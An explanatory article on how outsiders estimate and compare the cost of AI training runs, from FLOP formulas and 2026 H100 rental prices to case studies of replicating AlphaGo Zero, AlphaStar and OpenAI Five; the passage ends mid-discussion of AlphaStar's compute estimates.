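# What it costs to replicate a frontier AI training run, and who can pay

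## How the cost of a training run is estimated

A frontier training run is one of the largest computations used to train an AI model up to that time. It uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers rarely publish what a run cost, so most dollar figures come from outsiders, who estimate the cost from the size of the model, the number of chips or the length of the run. Two careful outsiders can start from the same facts and reach figures ten times apart, because "cost" can mean several different things.

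People use these figures to argue about who else could have done the same. After OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in 2020, some observers argued that the compute had been cheap compared with other large projects, so rivals lacked conviction rather than money. Others point to how fast costs have grown since then and conclude that only a handful of companies can take part. Both sides need a price and a definition of "the same", and much of their disagreement comes from using different definitions.

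### Three meanings of replication

A laboratory *repeats the recipe* when it uses a published description to train a system of the same design and size, as Meta set out to do in 2022 with OPT-175B, its counterpart to GPT-3. The final run should cost about as much as the original developer's, minus any savings from chips that have since come to deliver more computing per dollar. With a good description, the laboratory also needs less trial and error.

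*Matching later*, a looser standard, means reaching the same performance by any method at any time after the original announcement. The price of doing so falls in most years because chips get cheaper per operation and training methods improve.

*Keeping pace* means producing models that equal the best ones while they are still the best, so waiting does not help. According to *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed public study of the subject, the cost of the final training run for frontier models has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, an organisation that kept pace for four years would end up paying about 33 times as much per run as at the start. A university consortium might well match a famous model two years late but still have no chance of keeping pace with its maker.

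### Counting the operations

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. During training, text is run through the model, the error in each prediction is measured, and every parameter is shifted slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A large model is trained on hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens.

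Nearly all of the work is multiplying and adding decimal numbers, and one such operation is one FLOP. AI chips do enormous numbers of these operations at once. Most of these chips are graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia, such as the A100 of 2020 and the H100 of 2022, but Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). A speed in FLOP per second is easy to confuse with an amount of work in FLOP. The petaflop/s-day, a unit common in older papers, is the amount of work done in a day at 10^15 operations per second, or about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

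An outsider who knows the size of the model and the amount of text can count the operations with one line:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations the chips perform for each parameter when they process one token. On the way forward through the model, they multiply the parameter by an incoming number and add the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. On the way back, they calculate how the error would change if the incoming number were different, which is needed to correct earlier layers, and how it would change if the parameter were different. Each of these calculations takes a multiplication and an addition, so the way back takes four operations, bringing the total to six.

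The rule omits some computation, mainly the comparisons between tokens in a passage, which increase with the passage's length. This omission is minor for large models and passages of ordinary length. The rule does not work for systems that generate their own training material, such as by playing games against themselves, because producing the games can take far more computation than learning from them.

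Many recent models use only part of the network to process each token. Their designers split layers into many "experts", and a small routing component sends each token to a few of them. The parameters in the other experts add no operations for that token, so the formula uses only the active parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active, using the total would overstate the computation tenfold.

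Where a developer keeps the size of the model secret, the count can start from the hardware instead:

training FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the run achieves. It is always well below one, because chips have to wait for data from memory and other chips, and they sometimes break. Cottier and colleagues cite BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters published in 2022 by BigScience, an open research collaboration. Its A100 chips each performed about 150 trillion operations a second, against a peak of 312 trillion, a utilization of 48%.

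In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 2 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, close to 14,000 petaflop/s-days. The developer uses H100s, which have a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. At 40% of that peak, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Dividing the total FLOP by this rate gives 3 × 10^9 chip-seconds, or about 833,000 chip-hours, so a thousand chips would finish the run in about five weeks.

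Every method of estimating the cost of a training run uses the number of chip-hours. Some developers publish that number. When they don't, an outsider has to guess at least one of the inputs needed to calculate it, often the utilization, and Cottier and colleagues treat the number as known only to within a factor of about three.

### Amortized cost: what the run uses up

The next step is to put a price on the chip-hours. Cottier and colleagues do this in three ways. Their preferred method estimates how much value the hardware loses during the run.

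The study starts with the price of the chips, then adds the cost of the other hardware they need. Including the rest of the server, with its CPUs, memory and internal wiring, brings the price to roughly 1.64 times that of the bare chips. Networking between servers makes up about 19% of the cost of a whole cluster, so the study multiplies the server price by a further 1.23. Google has never sold its TPUs, so the study estimates their price at about $5,000 a chip, the geometric mean of a low figure based on manufacturing cost and a high figure based on the price of a comparable GPU.

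Hardware loses value as better hardware appears. The study sets the rate of loss, r, at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which is the rate at which AI chips had been improving in performance per dollar. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so after a year a chip is worth 10^(−0.14), or 72%, of what it cost, and after a little over two years about half. The value at the start of the run is therefore

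start value per chip = acquisition cost per chip ÷ exp(years since the chip became available × r × ln 10)

and the part of it that the run consumes is

amortized cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × r × ln 10

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and r × ln 10 comes to 0.32. The second formula treats the loss of value as a straight line, although it is really a curve. For a run of a full year the straight line gives a loss of 32% and the curve 28%, and most runs are far shorter, so the shortcut does little harm.

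Electricity comes on top:

energy cost = price per kilowatt-hour × rated power of the hardware × average share of rated power drawn × data-center overhead × chip-hours

The study assumes that GPUs draw 75% of their rated power on average and TPUs 43%. It then multiplies this power by 1.1 for data centers run by the largest cloud companies, and by 1.25 for others, to account for cooling and power distribution.

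BLOOM makes a good test because its chip-hours are public. The run used 1,161,261 hours on A100s, or 133 chip-years. An A100 cost $15,000 in 2020, and adding its share of the server (a factor of 1.66 for this chip) and of the network brings that to about $30,600. If the run started a year and a half after the chips became available, each was by then worth about $18,900. The formula therefore gives 18,900 × 133 × 0.32, or $0.8 million, which matches the figure that Cottier and colleagues report. Electricity adds only about $70,000, assuming plausible values of 8 cents a kilowatt-hour and 0.8 kilowatts of rated power per chip.

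Across the models in the study, chips account for 44% of this kind of cost on average, the rest of the server for 29%, the network for 17% and energy for 9%. The calculation leaves out the building and the people who run it, which is a significant omission. *The finances of AI*, a running summary by Epoch AI, the research institute where several of the study's authors worked, puts servers at only 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data center.

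The amortized cost also applies only to a company that owns the cluster, had work for it before the run and will have work for it afterwards. Anyone else must first pay the acquisition cost, the price of buying all the hardware outright, which Cottier and colleagues estimate at ten to a hundred times the amortized cost. For GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, they estimate an acquisition cost of $800 million and an amortized cost of $40 million.

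### Cloud price: what a tenant would pay

The cloud-price approach multiplies the chip-hours used in a training run by the rental price of a chip-hour, and the main difficulty is choosing that price. Cottier and colleagues collected 90 historical rental prices and matched each model to a price based on the chip it ran on, the cloud company its developer would most likely have used, and the probable date of the deal. By default they used the price for a three-year commitment, even for runs of a few weeks, because it seemed closest to what a large customer would be quoted. They had asked cloud companies for quotes and found that real prices are negotiable and can be well below public list prices.

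Estimates based on cloud prices are about twice as high on average as amortized costs. Rent has to cover the building, the landlord's staff, the hours when nobody rents the chip, and a profit. The authors recommend the amortized method for frontier models wherever the data allow it, because the developers mostly own their chips or have private agreements with a cloud company. That method is sound for estimating what a run cost the company that did it, but a newcomer who wants to repeat the run owns no cluster, so the cloud price is a better estimate of what the newcomer would pay.

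The few training runs with known costs don't show which method is better. For BLOOM, the cloud method gives $1.99 million. The whole project, including experiments, cost about $3 million, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy. From this, Cottier and colleagues infer that the run cost about $1.2 million, which falls between their two estimates. For OPT-175B, Meta's logbook records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The cloud method's estimate was 25% below that figure, and the amortized method's was 65% below it.

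### Development cost: experiments and people

The final training run accounts for only part of the compute used to develop a frontier model. Developers also train smaller trial models and make failed attempts before the final run, then fine-tune and evaluate the model after it. Cottier and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the compute of the final run by a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2.

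The evidence for the factor is thin, as its source acknowledges. Adding the smaller versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI described raises the total to 1.14 times the main run, and the real figure must be higher because this leaves out failures and unpublished trials. For BLOOM, smaller models took about 63% of the compute. The OPT-175B team put its total at roughly twice the largest run. A published estimate for Meta's AI infrastructure as a whole gives a 1:2 ratio of experiments to training. All of these figures date from 2022 or before, and there is newer evidence on how much compute the leading laboratories now use for experiments.

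Staff costs are estimated just as roughly. For GPT-3, OPT-175B and GPT-4, the estimate takes the number of contributors listed on each model's paper, assumes that a typical one spent about 20% of full working time on the project (with a range from 5% to 80%), and multiplies by a median yearly compensation of $330,000, including equity. For Google's Gemini Ultra, it uses a different share of working time for each type of contributor, with a median of only about 1% for the 428 people listed simply as "Contributors". Across the four models, research staff account for 29% to 49% of development cost, hardware for 47% to 64%, and energy for 2% to 6%. Without equity, the staff share falls to between 19% and 33%. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, partly because Google gets its own chips cheaply and partly because its paper names 941 people, whose work may still be overestimated.

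A developer that repeats a published training recipe can skip some of these experiments, but one trying to keep pace with the frontier can skip almost none, because nobody has published the recipe for the next model. The price of the final run therefore understates the cost of competing at the frontier more than the cost of copying an existing model.

### How fast the costs grew

To estimate the trend in training costs, Cottier and colleagues started with a database of 796 notable AI models and kept the 276 that were released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and had an estimate of training compute. From these they selected the 41 that ranked among the ten largest by compute when they were released. The amortized cost of hardware and energy for the final run grew 2.4 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At cloud prices, which were available for 36 of the models,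 the cost grew 2.5 times a year. Leaving out the models trained on TPUs, whose prices are partly guesswork, raises the growth rate to about 3 times a year. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) summarises an earlier edition, which covered 45 models and found growth of 2.6 times a year at cloud prices. Those figures are still quoted.

The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the cost estimate for any single model. An error that affects all models alike, such as a wrong markup for servers, shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. For an individual model trained on GPUs, the 90% interval for the amortized cost runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate, and for one trained on TPUs, from 0.2 to 5 times. An estimate of $40 million for a GPU-trained model is thus compatible with a true cost of $12 million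 or $160 million.

Extrapolating the cost trend from GPT-4, the study projected that the most expensive publicly announced training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. This figure covers only the final training run, with the cost of the hardware amortized. Renting the hardware would cost about twice as much, and the total cost of developing the model is higher still.

### What an hour of an H100 costs

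The price of a chip-hour can change a cost estimate as much as any uncertainty about the model. Nadăș, Dioșan and colleagues (2026) paid $1.35 an hour for an H100 in *Building Large-Scale English—Romanian Literary Translation Resources with Open Models*, a university project on a small budget. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) used published cloud prices in *Joules-to-GDP*, a study of the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy. In July 2026, the on-demand rate at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was $55.04 an hour for a machine with eight H100s, or $6.88 per chip, about five times what the university project paid.

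Large customers usually pay neither the on-demand price nor the lowest marketplace price. On-demand customers are paying for the right to stop renting at any hour, and the lowest offers come from marketplaces that may have only a few chips available. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that most of the volume is in privately negotiated contracts of six months or more. SemiAnalysis surveys more than a hundred buyers and sellers every month. It estimates that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, after two years in which prices for the ageing chip were widely expected to keep falling. Demand for running AI models had outgrown the supply of newer chips, so customers kept the old ones.

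The estimated cost of a training run depends on which rental price index is used. In the price history that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the composite of many kinds of H100 rental stayed within a few cents of $2.80 per GPU-hour from December 2025 to March 2026, while one-year contract prices rose by about a third. In April, the middle half of one-year contract prices ranged from $2.10 to $2.70, and on-demand chips had sold out.

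Prices for autumn 2026 are patchier. In mid-October an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated that month, shows listings from $1.49 to $6.98, with AWS asking $5.97 for capacity reserved and paid for in advance. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports that a provider in China quoted 84,000 yuan a month for a server on a five-year contract, though the deal had not yet closed. That is 14.58 yuan, or roughly $2, per chip-hour. In Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, an executive of IREN, which rents out AI chips, says a leading AI laboratory had contracted for H100s at double the original price,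 but he does not give the price itself.

A reasonable estimate for a long contract in late 2026 is $2 to $3 per H100-hour. The hypothetical run of 833,000 chip-hours would cost the following amounts at different rental rates.

| Rent | Per H100-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Nadăș and colleagues' price | $1.35 | $1.1 million |
| One-year contract, April 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.10–2.70 | $1.7–2.2 million |
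| Transactions, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $2.3 million |
| Median advertised price, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | $2.9 million |
| AWS, reserved and prepaid, October 2026 (IntuitionLabs) | $5.97 | $5.0 million |
| AWS, on demand, July 2026 (Zeinali and colleagues) | $6.88 | $5.7 million |

For newer chips, the length of the commitment matters even more. IREN's executive cited $22 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment on a five-year contract and more than $40 million on a shorter one. SemiAnalysis estimates that 50 megawatts supports about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which makes the two prices roughly $5 and $9.50 per chip-hour. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the contracts that such companies have disclosed and found that prices on those of five years or longer were between a quarter and just under half of the short-term price.

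Large buyers do not always get a discount either. According to Dwarkesh's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 GB200 and GB300 chips. That is about $11 per chip-hour, which Dwarkesh puts at about twice the going short-term rate. He explains the premium by AI companies' need for security and very large clusters in one place, which the short-term market does not offer. The terms probably matter too, since the contract can be ended on ninety days' notice after an initial period.

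The amortized method also doesn't account for rising rents. If an H100 loses 0.14 orders of magnitude of its value a year, then four years after its release it should be worth little more than a quarter of its original price. Yet H100 rents rose 35% between January and October 2026, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, and every chip the firm tracked rented for more than a steady six-year decline in value would imply. An owner who trains on its own H100s gives up the rent it could have collected. The formula leaves out this lost rent, so it probably underestimates the cost of 2026 runs on older chips. Cottier and colleagues tested other rates of depreciation and found that even 0.3 orders of magnitude a year raised costs by only 30% on average, but they always assumed that old chips lose value steadily.

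In late 2026, S&P Global Energy, whose Platts service has long published reference prices for oil and gas, announced daily price assessments for the H100 and three newer Nvidia chips. The assessments cover on-demand and interruptible rentals, so prices for the negotiated long-term contracts that large training runs depend on will remain hard to find.

### Where estimates go wrong

A common mistake is to divide the operations by a chip's peak speed as though the run had achieved it. For BLOOM, this would have halved the estimated chip-hours, and so the estimated cost. Data sheets can add to the error because they list several peak speeds for one chip. The peaks are higher for shorter number formats and for a mode, seldom used in training, that skips zeros. Using the highest speed listed for an H100 can understate the cost by a factor of four, even before accounting for utilization.

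Prices and hardware counts may also refer to groups of chips. The AWS price of $55.04 is for eight H100s, so treating it as the price of one overstates the cost of a run eightfold. The Chinese quote of 84,000 yuan is per "unit", and readers can tell that a unit is a server with eight chips only from the hourly price beside it. Conversely, if a paper gives the number of servers or boards, a reader who counts each as a single chip will underestimate the cost.

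The most common error is comparing different kinds of cost. BLOOM's final run cost $0.8 million counting only the hardware value it used up, or $2 million at cloud prices. The whole project, including experiments, cost about $3 million, and buying the 384 chips with their servers and network would have cost close to $12 million. Each figure is a fair estimate of what BLOOM cost, yet the largest is fifteen times the smallest. A writer who compares one model's amortized cost with another's hardware purchase can therefore make either model look cheaper. The gap is wider still at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that covers everything the company does with its chips, including serving customers, so it is a poor guide to the cost of any one training run.

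## AlphaGo Zero: an expensive Go program that volunteers matched

In October 2017 DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying human games, starting from only the rules and random moves. After 36 hours of training it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after three days it beat that version by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger version for 40 days. Facebook had a superhuman program of the same design within six months, and volunteers reached superhuman strength by donating time on their own graphics cards, even though people often quote $35 million as the price of repeating DeepMind's work.

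### Why self-play is expensive

AlphaGo Zero learned by playing both sides of every game and training on the results, a method called *self-play*. Given a board position, its neural network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore many possible continuations, and this search usually finds better moves than the network alone. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves that came out best in the search, and its estimate towards the actual winner. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

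Each step of the search requires a new run of the network, and these runs use most of the computation. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that in the three-day run, the program played 4.9 million games and used 1,600 search steps per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. At roughly 200 moves a game, that is about 1.6 trillion runs of the network. Training used 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or 1.4 billion positions. Learning from a position takes about three times as much computation as evaluating it, so training required about as much computation as 4 billion runs. Generating the games therefore took several hundred times as much computation as learning from them.

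### Counting the machines from the games

DeepMind did not disclose how many machines played these games. Dan Huang, in *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), worked the number out from what they had produced:

machines = games × moves per game × seconds per move ÷ seconds in the run

A single machine that spends 0.4 seconds on each move can make 648,000 moves in 72 hours. Huang assumed an average game of 211 moves, so 4.9 million games come to about 1.03 billion moves, which would have taken 1,595 machines 72 hours. He assumed each machine had four TPUs, for a total of 6,380. Google's cloud service rented TPUs for $6.50 an hour each, so using them all for 72 hours would have cost $2.99 million.

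For the 40-day run, DeepMind reported 29 million games and a network with twice as many layers. Huang assumed that each move took twice as long, or 0.8 seconds. That gives 1.36 million machine-hours, or 5.4 million TPU-hours, at a cost of $35.4 million. Playing the same games in half the time would take twice as many machines, so the cost would not change.

The calculation for the longer run gives about 1,416 machines, close to the 1,595 for the shorter one, as one would expect if DeepMind used much the same cluster for both. That makes the doubled thinking time plausible, but it doesn't test the assumptions that both calculations share.

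The most doubtful of these is the four TPUs per machine. In their main text, Silver and colleagues give that number for the machine that played the match against the older AlphaGo, and the machines that generated training games may have had different hardware. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, allows a rough check because its chip count is public. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go in 34 hours, at 0.2 seconds a move, on 5,000 TPUs. Huang's formula gives 7,240 machines for this run. At four TPUs each, that would be about 29,000 TPUs, nearly six times the real number. At one TPU each, it would be 7,240, about 45% too high.

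The check is rough, because the later journal version of the AlphaZero paper gives 13 days of training for Go, apparently for a different run. Still, the check suggests that Huang's figures are several times too high. With one TPU per machine, the three-day run would have cost about $750,000 and the 40-day run $8.8 million.

Huang also seems to have used the price of the wrong chip. That journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), states that AlphaGo Zero ran on first-generation TPUs in its matches and that AlphaZero generated its training games on the same kind. DeepMind probably used them for AlphaGo Zero's training games too. But the TPU that Google rented out for $6.50 an hour was a second-generation board of four newer chips, with a combined peak of 180 trillion operations a second. Huang multiplied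 the hours the old chips needed by the price of the new boards. Someone renting the new boards would have needed fewer hours, so this error also makes the estimate too high.

None of this tells us what DeepMind itself paid, and Huang offered his figure only as a ballpark for someone outside Google.

### OpenAI's count of the operations

*AI and compute* (OpenAI, 2018) estimates that training AlphaGo Zero took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is roughly half of what GPT-3 took. It does not estimate the price. Its chart of well-known training runs since 2012 became famous for showing that the compute in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months, a rise of more than 300,000 times in under six years. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were at the top of the chart, so this growth rate depended heavily on the estimates for these two.

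OpenAI counted the training operations directly when it had enough detail. Otherwise it estimated them from the hardware, usually assuming 33% utilization. It aimed to be accurate to within a factor of two or three. DeepMind had not published a chip count for AlphaGo Zero, but an outsider can count the operations.

The network in the 40-day run had 40 blocks of two main layers each. In each layer, at each of the board's 361 points, a 3 × 3 filter connects 256 inputs to 256 outputs. Each layer therefore needs 9 × 256 × 256 × 361, or about 213 million, multiplications and as many additions, so one pass through all 80 layers takes about 34 billion FLOP. The run needed 29 million × 211 × 1,600, or 9.8 trillion, passes, for a total of 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3,900 petaflop/s-days. The true figure is probably lower, because a search can reuse results it has already computed. OpenAI does not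 specify which of the two runs its point represents, but it is almost certainly the longer one, because the same count for the three-day run gives only about 330 petaflop/s-days.

Huang's estimate and OpenAI's can be compared by converting OpenAI's to a rental price. OpenAI's 1,860 petaflop/s-days would take about 750,000 hours on the boards that Google rented out, at 33% utilization, and cost $4.9 million. Huang's figure for the same run is seven times as high. His method charges for every hour that a chip is assigned to a game, even if the chip is mostly idle, while OpenAI's counts only the computation done. If the run took as many operations as OpenAI estimated, Huang's 5.4 million TPU-hours imply that the boards ran at less than 5% of their peak speed. OpenAI also believed at the time that the hardware for the largest training runs cost less than $10 million to *buy*, which is hard to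 reconcile with a rental bill of $35 million.

### ELF OpenGo: the recipe repeated

The best evidence on the price comes from a replication by Facebook's AI researchers, who built ELF OpenGo, an open-source copy of DeepMind's method. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes the main training run, which used 2,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs to play the games and eight more to train a network the same size as the one in DeepMind's three-day run. The program reached superhuman strength in 9 days, and the whole run took about 16 days and 20 million games.

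Facebook had tested an earlier prototype in April 2018, six months after DeepMind's announcement. It played five games against each of four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, and won all 20. The program ran on a single GPU with 50 seconds a move, while the humans had no time limit. It also won 980 games and lost 18 against Leela Zero, until then the strongest open-source Go program. The researchers had changed the code while training the prototype, so nobody could reproduce it exactly, but they rated the final model about 150 Elo points stronger.

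ELF OpenGo is a clear case of repeating the recipe, although DeepMind's papers left out several settings, including one that balances the search between promising moves and unexplored ones. The Facebook team had to find workable values by experiment. DeepMind had released neither its code nor its trained network, so the two programs could not play each other. Tian and colleagues call their program only "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's 20-block models.

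The Facebook run took about 768,000 GPU-hours, which works out to about 26 games per GPU-hour at 1,600 search steps a move. At that rate, the 4.9 million games of the three-day run would take about 188,000 GPU-hours. The 40-day run, with its larger network, would take about 2.2 million. The last row of the table shows what these hours would cost at an assumed rent of $2.50 per GPU-hour.

| Basis of the estimate | 3-day run | 40-day run |
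|---|---|---|
| Huang: four TPUs per machine | $3.0 million | $35.4 million |
| Huang's method with one TPU per machine | $0.75 million | $8.8 million |
| OpenAI's operation count, on rented TPUs at 33% utilization | – | $4.9 million |
| ELF OpenGo's games per GPU-hour, at an assumed $2.50 | $0.5 million | $5.6 million |

The lower three estimates share few assumptions and agree within a factor of two, so the 40-day run would probably have cost an outsider $5 million to $9 million in chip rental. The 100–0 victory that made headlines came from the three-day run, which would have cost less than $1 million. These figures leave out staff and failed experiments, and they assume that someone would rent out thousands of chips at once.

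### Leela Zero: the recipe repeated slowly

The programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero in 2017. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) notes that its computing came from contributors who donated GPU time. They paid for the hardware and electricity themselves, and there is no reliable total of what they spent. The project ran for several years, and a bug slowed learning during the first 10% to 15% of its run.

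The volunteers began by repeating the recipe and later went beyond it. They enlarged the network in stages to 40 blocks, the size DeepMind had used in its 40-day run, and at times trained on games generated by ELF OpenGo's networks. The last Leela Zero networks were well ahead of ELF OpenGo in tests where both programs searched the same number of positions, although the larger network needs more computation per position. The volunteers overtook Facebook, but they took longer and had some help from Facebook's published work.

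### KataGo: the same strength with fewer than 30 chips

David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street soon cut the cost much further. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) presented his program KataGo, which learned from self-play on about 27 V100s for 19 days. That is 1.4 GPU-years, about 50 times less than the roughly 74 used for ELF OpenGo. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the run would cost roughly $31,000. KataGo beat ELF OpenGo in 239 of 400 games when both searched equally far, and in up to 254 of 400 when both had the same time on the same chip.

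To find out where the saving came from, Wu repeated the first two days of training, removing one component each time. He measured how much longer the program took to reach the same strength.

| What KataGo does differently | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Searches deeply on a quarter of moves and briefly on the rest, so it finishes more games | 1.37 |
| Forces the search to try unlikely moves, then removes the bad ones from the training data | 1.25 |
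| Gives the network summaries of the whole board | 1.60 |
| Also predicts the opponent's next reply | 1.30 |
| Also predicts the final score and who will own each point | 1.65 |
| Feeds in some Go knowledge, such as which stones are close to capture | 1.55 |

Predicting who owns each point shows how such a saving can arise. In ordinary self-play, a game of 200 moves yields only a win or a loss, with no indication of which part of the board decided it. When the network also predicts the owner of every point, its errors show where it misjudged the position, so it needs fewer games to learn as much.

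The six factors multiply to a speed-up of 9.1, well short of 50. Wu suspects that the short tests understate the gains, because several of the changes helped more as training went on. Differences in software and infrastructure may explain part of the rest. KataGo also started with a small network that needed less compute, and enlarged it in steps. The figure of 50 is a fair measure of the hardware saved, but Wu could not afford to run ELF OpenGo's setup himself for an exact comparison, and nobody has fully worked out how much each difference contributed.

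His comparison with DeepMind is less certain. Wu puts AlphaZero's Go run at 41 TPU-years, which is three days on 5,000 TPUs, but the journal paper gives 13 days. The $31,000 also doesn't include his experiments. The ten test runs lasted about two days each, about as long in total as the main run.

KataGo matched the earlier programs with a cheaper method about two years after AlphaGo Zero. Its code and networks are public, and Wu reports that several people have used the code to train strong amateur-level programs from scratch on single GPUs within days.

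### Why this result was easy to repeat

Besides Facebook and the volunteers, Tencent released PhoenixGo with a trained network, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), and Tian and colleagues list several more open-source and commercial programs. The claim that rivals lacked conviction rather than money fits large technology companies well in this case, since those that wanted a superhuman Go program soon had one. It fits universities less well. Tian and colleagues described thousands of TPUs as "an unattainable level of compute for the majority of the research community", and most researchers could not afford to train such a program until KataGo brought the cost down.

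Several things made AlphaGo Zero easier to replicate. DeepMind had published the method, apart from some settings. The rules of Go are exact and short, so any computer can simulate the game perfectly and generate unlimited training data without collecting or licensing anything. Progress is easy to measure, because a better program wins more games. The standard to match also rose very little, since DeepMind's successor, AlphaZero, won only 61% of its games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

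Self-play is also unusually easy to split among many computers. Each game is independent, so a volunteer's computer can download the latest network, play a game and send back a small record over an ordinary internet connection. Only the learning needs closely connected chips, and it is a tiny part of the computation. A project can therefore use scattered home computers instead of a cluster of thousands of chips, though the run takes longer. Complex video games lack some of these advantages, and far fewer groups replicated AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which DeepMind and OpenAI built to play them.

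## AlphaStar and OpenAI Five: similar budgets, few repetitions

In 2019, DeepMind's AI program AlphaStar reached the highest league of StarCraft II, a video game in which two players build economies and armies to fight each other. The same year, another AI program, OpenAI Five, defeated the world champions at Dota 2, a team video game of five against five. At cloud prices, training either system cost a few million dollars once its method was finished, in the same range as AlphaGo Zero. Three Chinese companies later trained StarCraft programs using similar methods to AlphaStar's, but each attempted only part of the task.

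### Why AlphaStar needed a league

A StarCraft player can command hundreds of units in real time and cannot see most of what the opponent is doing. AlphaStar chooses among about 10^26 possible actions at each step and gets a win or loss result only after thousands of steps, so random play would almost never lead it to a good strategy. DeepMind therefore first trained the network to imitate human players, using 971,000 recorded games. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), imitation alone produced a program that played better than 84% of active players.

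Self-play then improved the program. But StarCraft strategies often beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program that plays only against itself may learn a counter to its current strategy, then a counter to that, and end up where it started. DeepMind therefore trained a *league* of programs with different goals. For each of the game's three races (playable factions), one main agent tried to beat every opponent, one exploiter looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, and two more looked for weaknesses in the whole league. The league also stored frozen copies of these agents as opponents, to keep the main agents from forgetting how to beat old strategies.

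The league made training more expensive, because DeepMind had to train twelve agents to get the three it wanted. Each of the twelve played 16,000 games at once.

### AlphaStar's cost and compute

DeepMind trained each agent on 32 third-generation TPUs for 44 days, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Google's cloud service charged $8 an hour for such a TPU, so the rent would have been

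12 agents × 32 TPUs × 44 days × 24 hours × $8 = $3,244,032

This is the figure published in The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?*. As Google's sister company, DeepMind presumably paid less.

The same inputs give the compute. One of these TPUs has a peak speed of 420 trillion operations a second. At an assumed utilization of 33%, the run took

12 × 32 × 44 × 86,400 seconds × 4.2 × 10^14 × 0.33 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

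or about 2,300 petaflop/s-days, slightly more than OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero.

Both results count a "TPU" as a board of four chips with two cores each, the unit Google again rented out. The $8 price and the 420 trillion operations both apply to a whole board. The paper's description of the hardware confirms this reading, since each agent used 16 devices of eight cores to choose moves and another 128 cores to learn, for a total of 256 cores, or 32 boards. If DeepMind had meant single chips, the cost would fall to about $0.8 million and the compute to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The Register calls the units chips, but it counts eight cores in each, so its price is right.

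The $3.24 million excludes the ordinary processors that ran the game. Vinyals and colleagues report roughly 150 processors with 28 cores each for every agent, or 50,400 cores in all, which comes to 53 million core-hours over 44 days. DeepMind used cheap capacity that the cloud operator could take back at any time, but even at an assumed one or two cents per core-hour, these processors would add $0.5 million to $1 million.

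### An estimate twelve times higher

An early outside estimate put AlphaStar's compute at 28,000 petaflop/s-days, or 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. It was based on the first version DeepMind presented, in January 2019, which played only one race. DeepMind said the league ran for 14 days with 16 TPUs for each agent, and a chart showed about 600 agents by the end. The estimate assumed that all 600 were then training at once, without sharing TPUs. That would require 4 × 10^18 operations a second at the end and about half as many on average, since the league started small. Over 14 days, that average gives 28,000 petaflop/s-days.

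The October paper shows why this is wrong. The league it describes produced almost 900 players, but only twelve agents were learning at any time. The rest were frozen copies, which needed no training hardware of their own.

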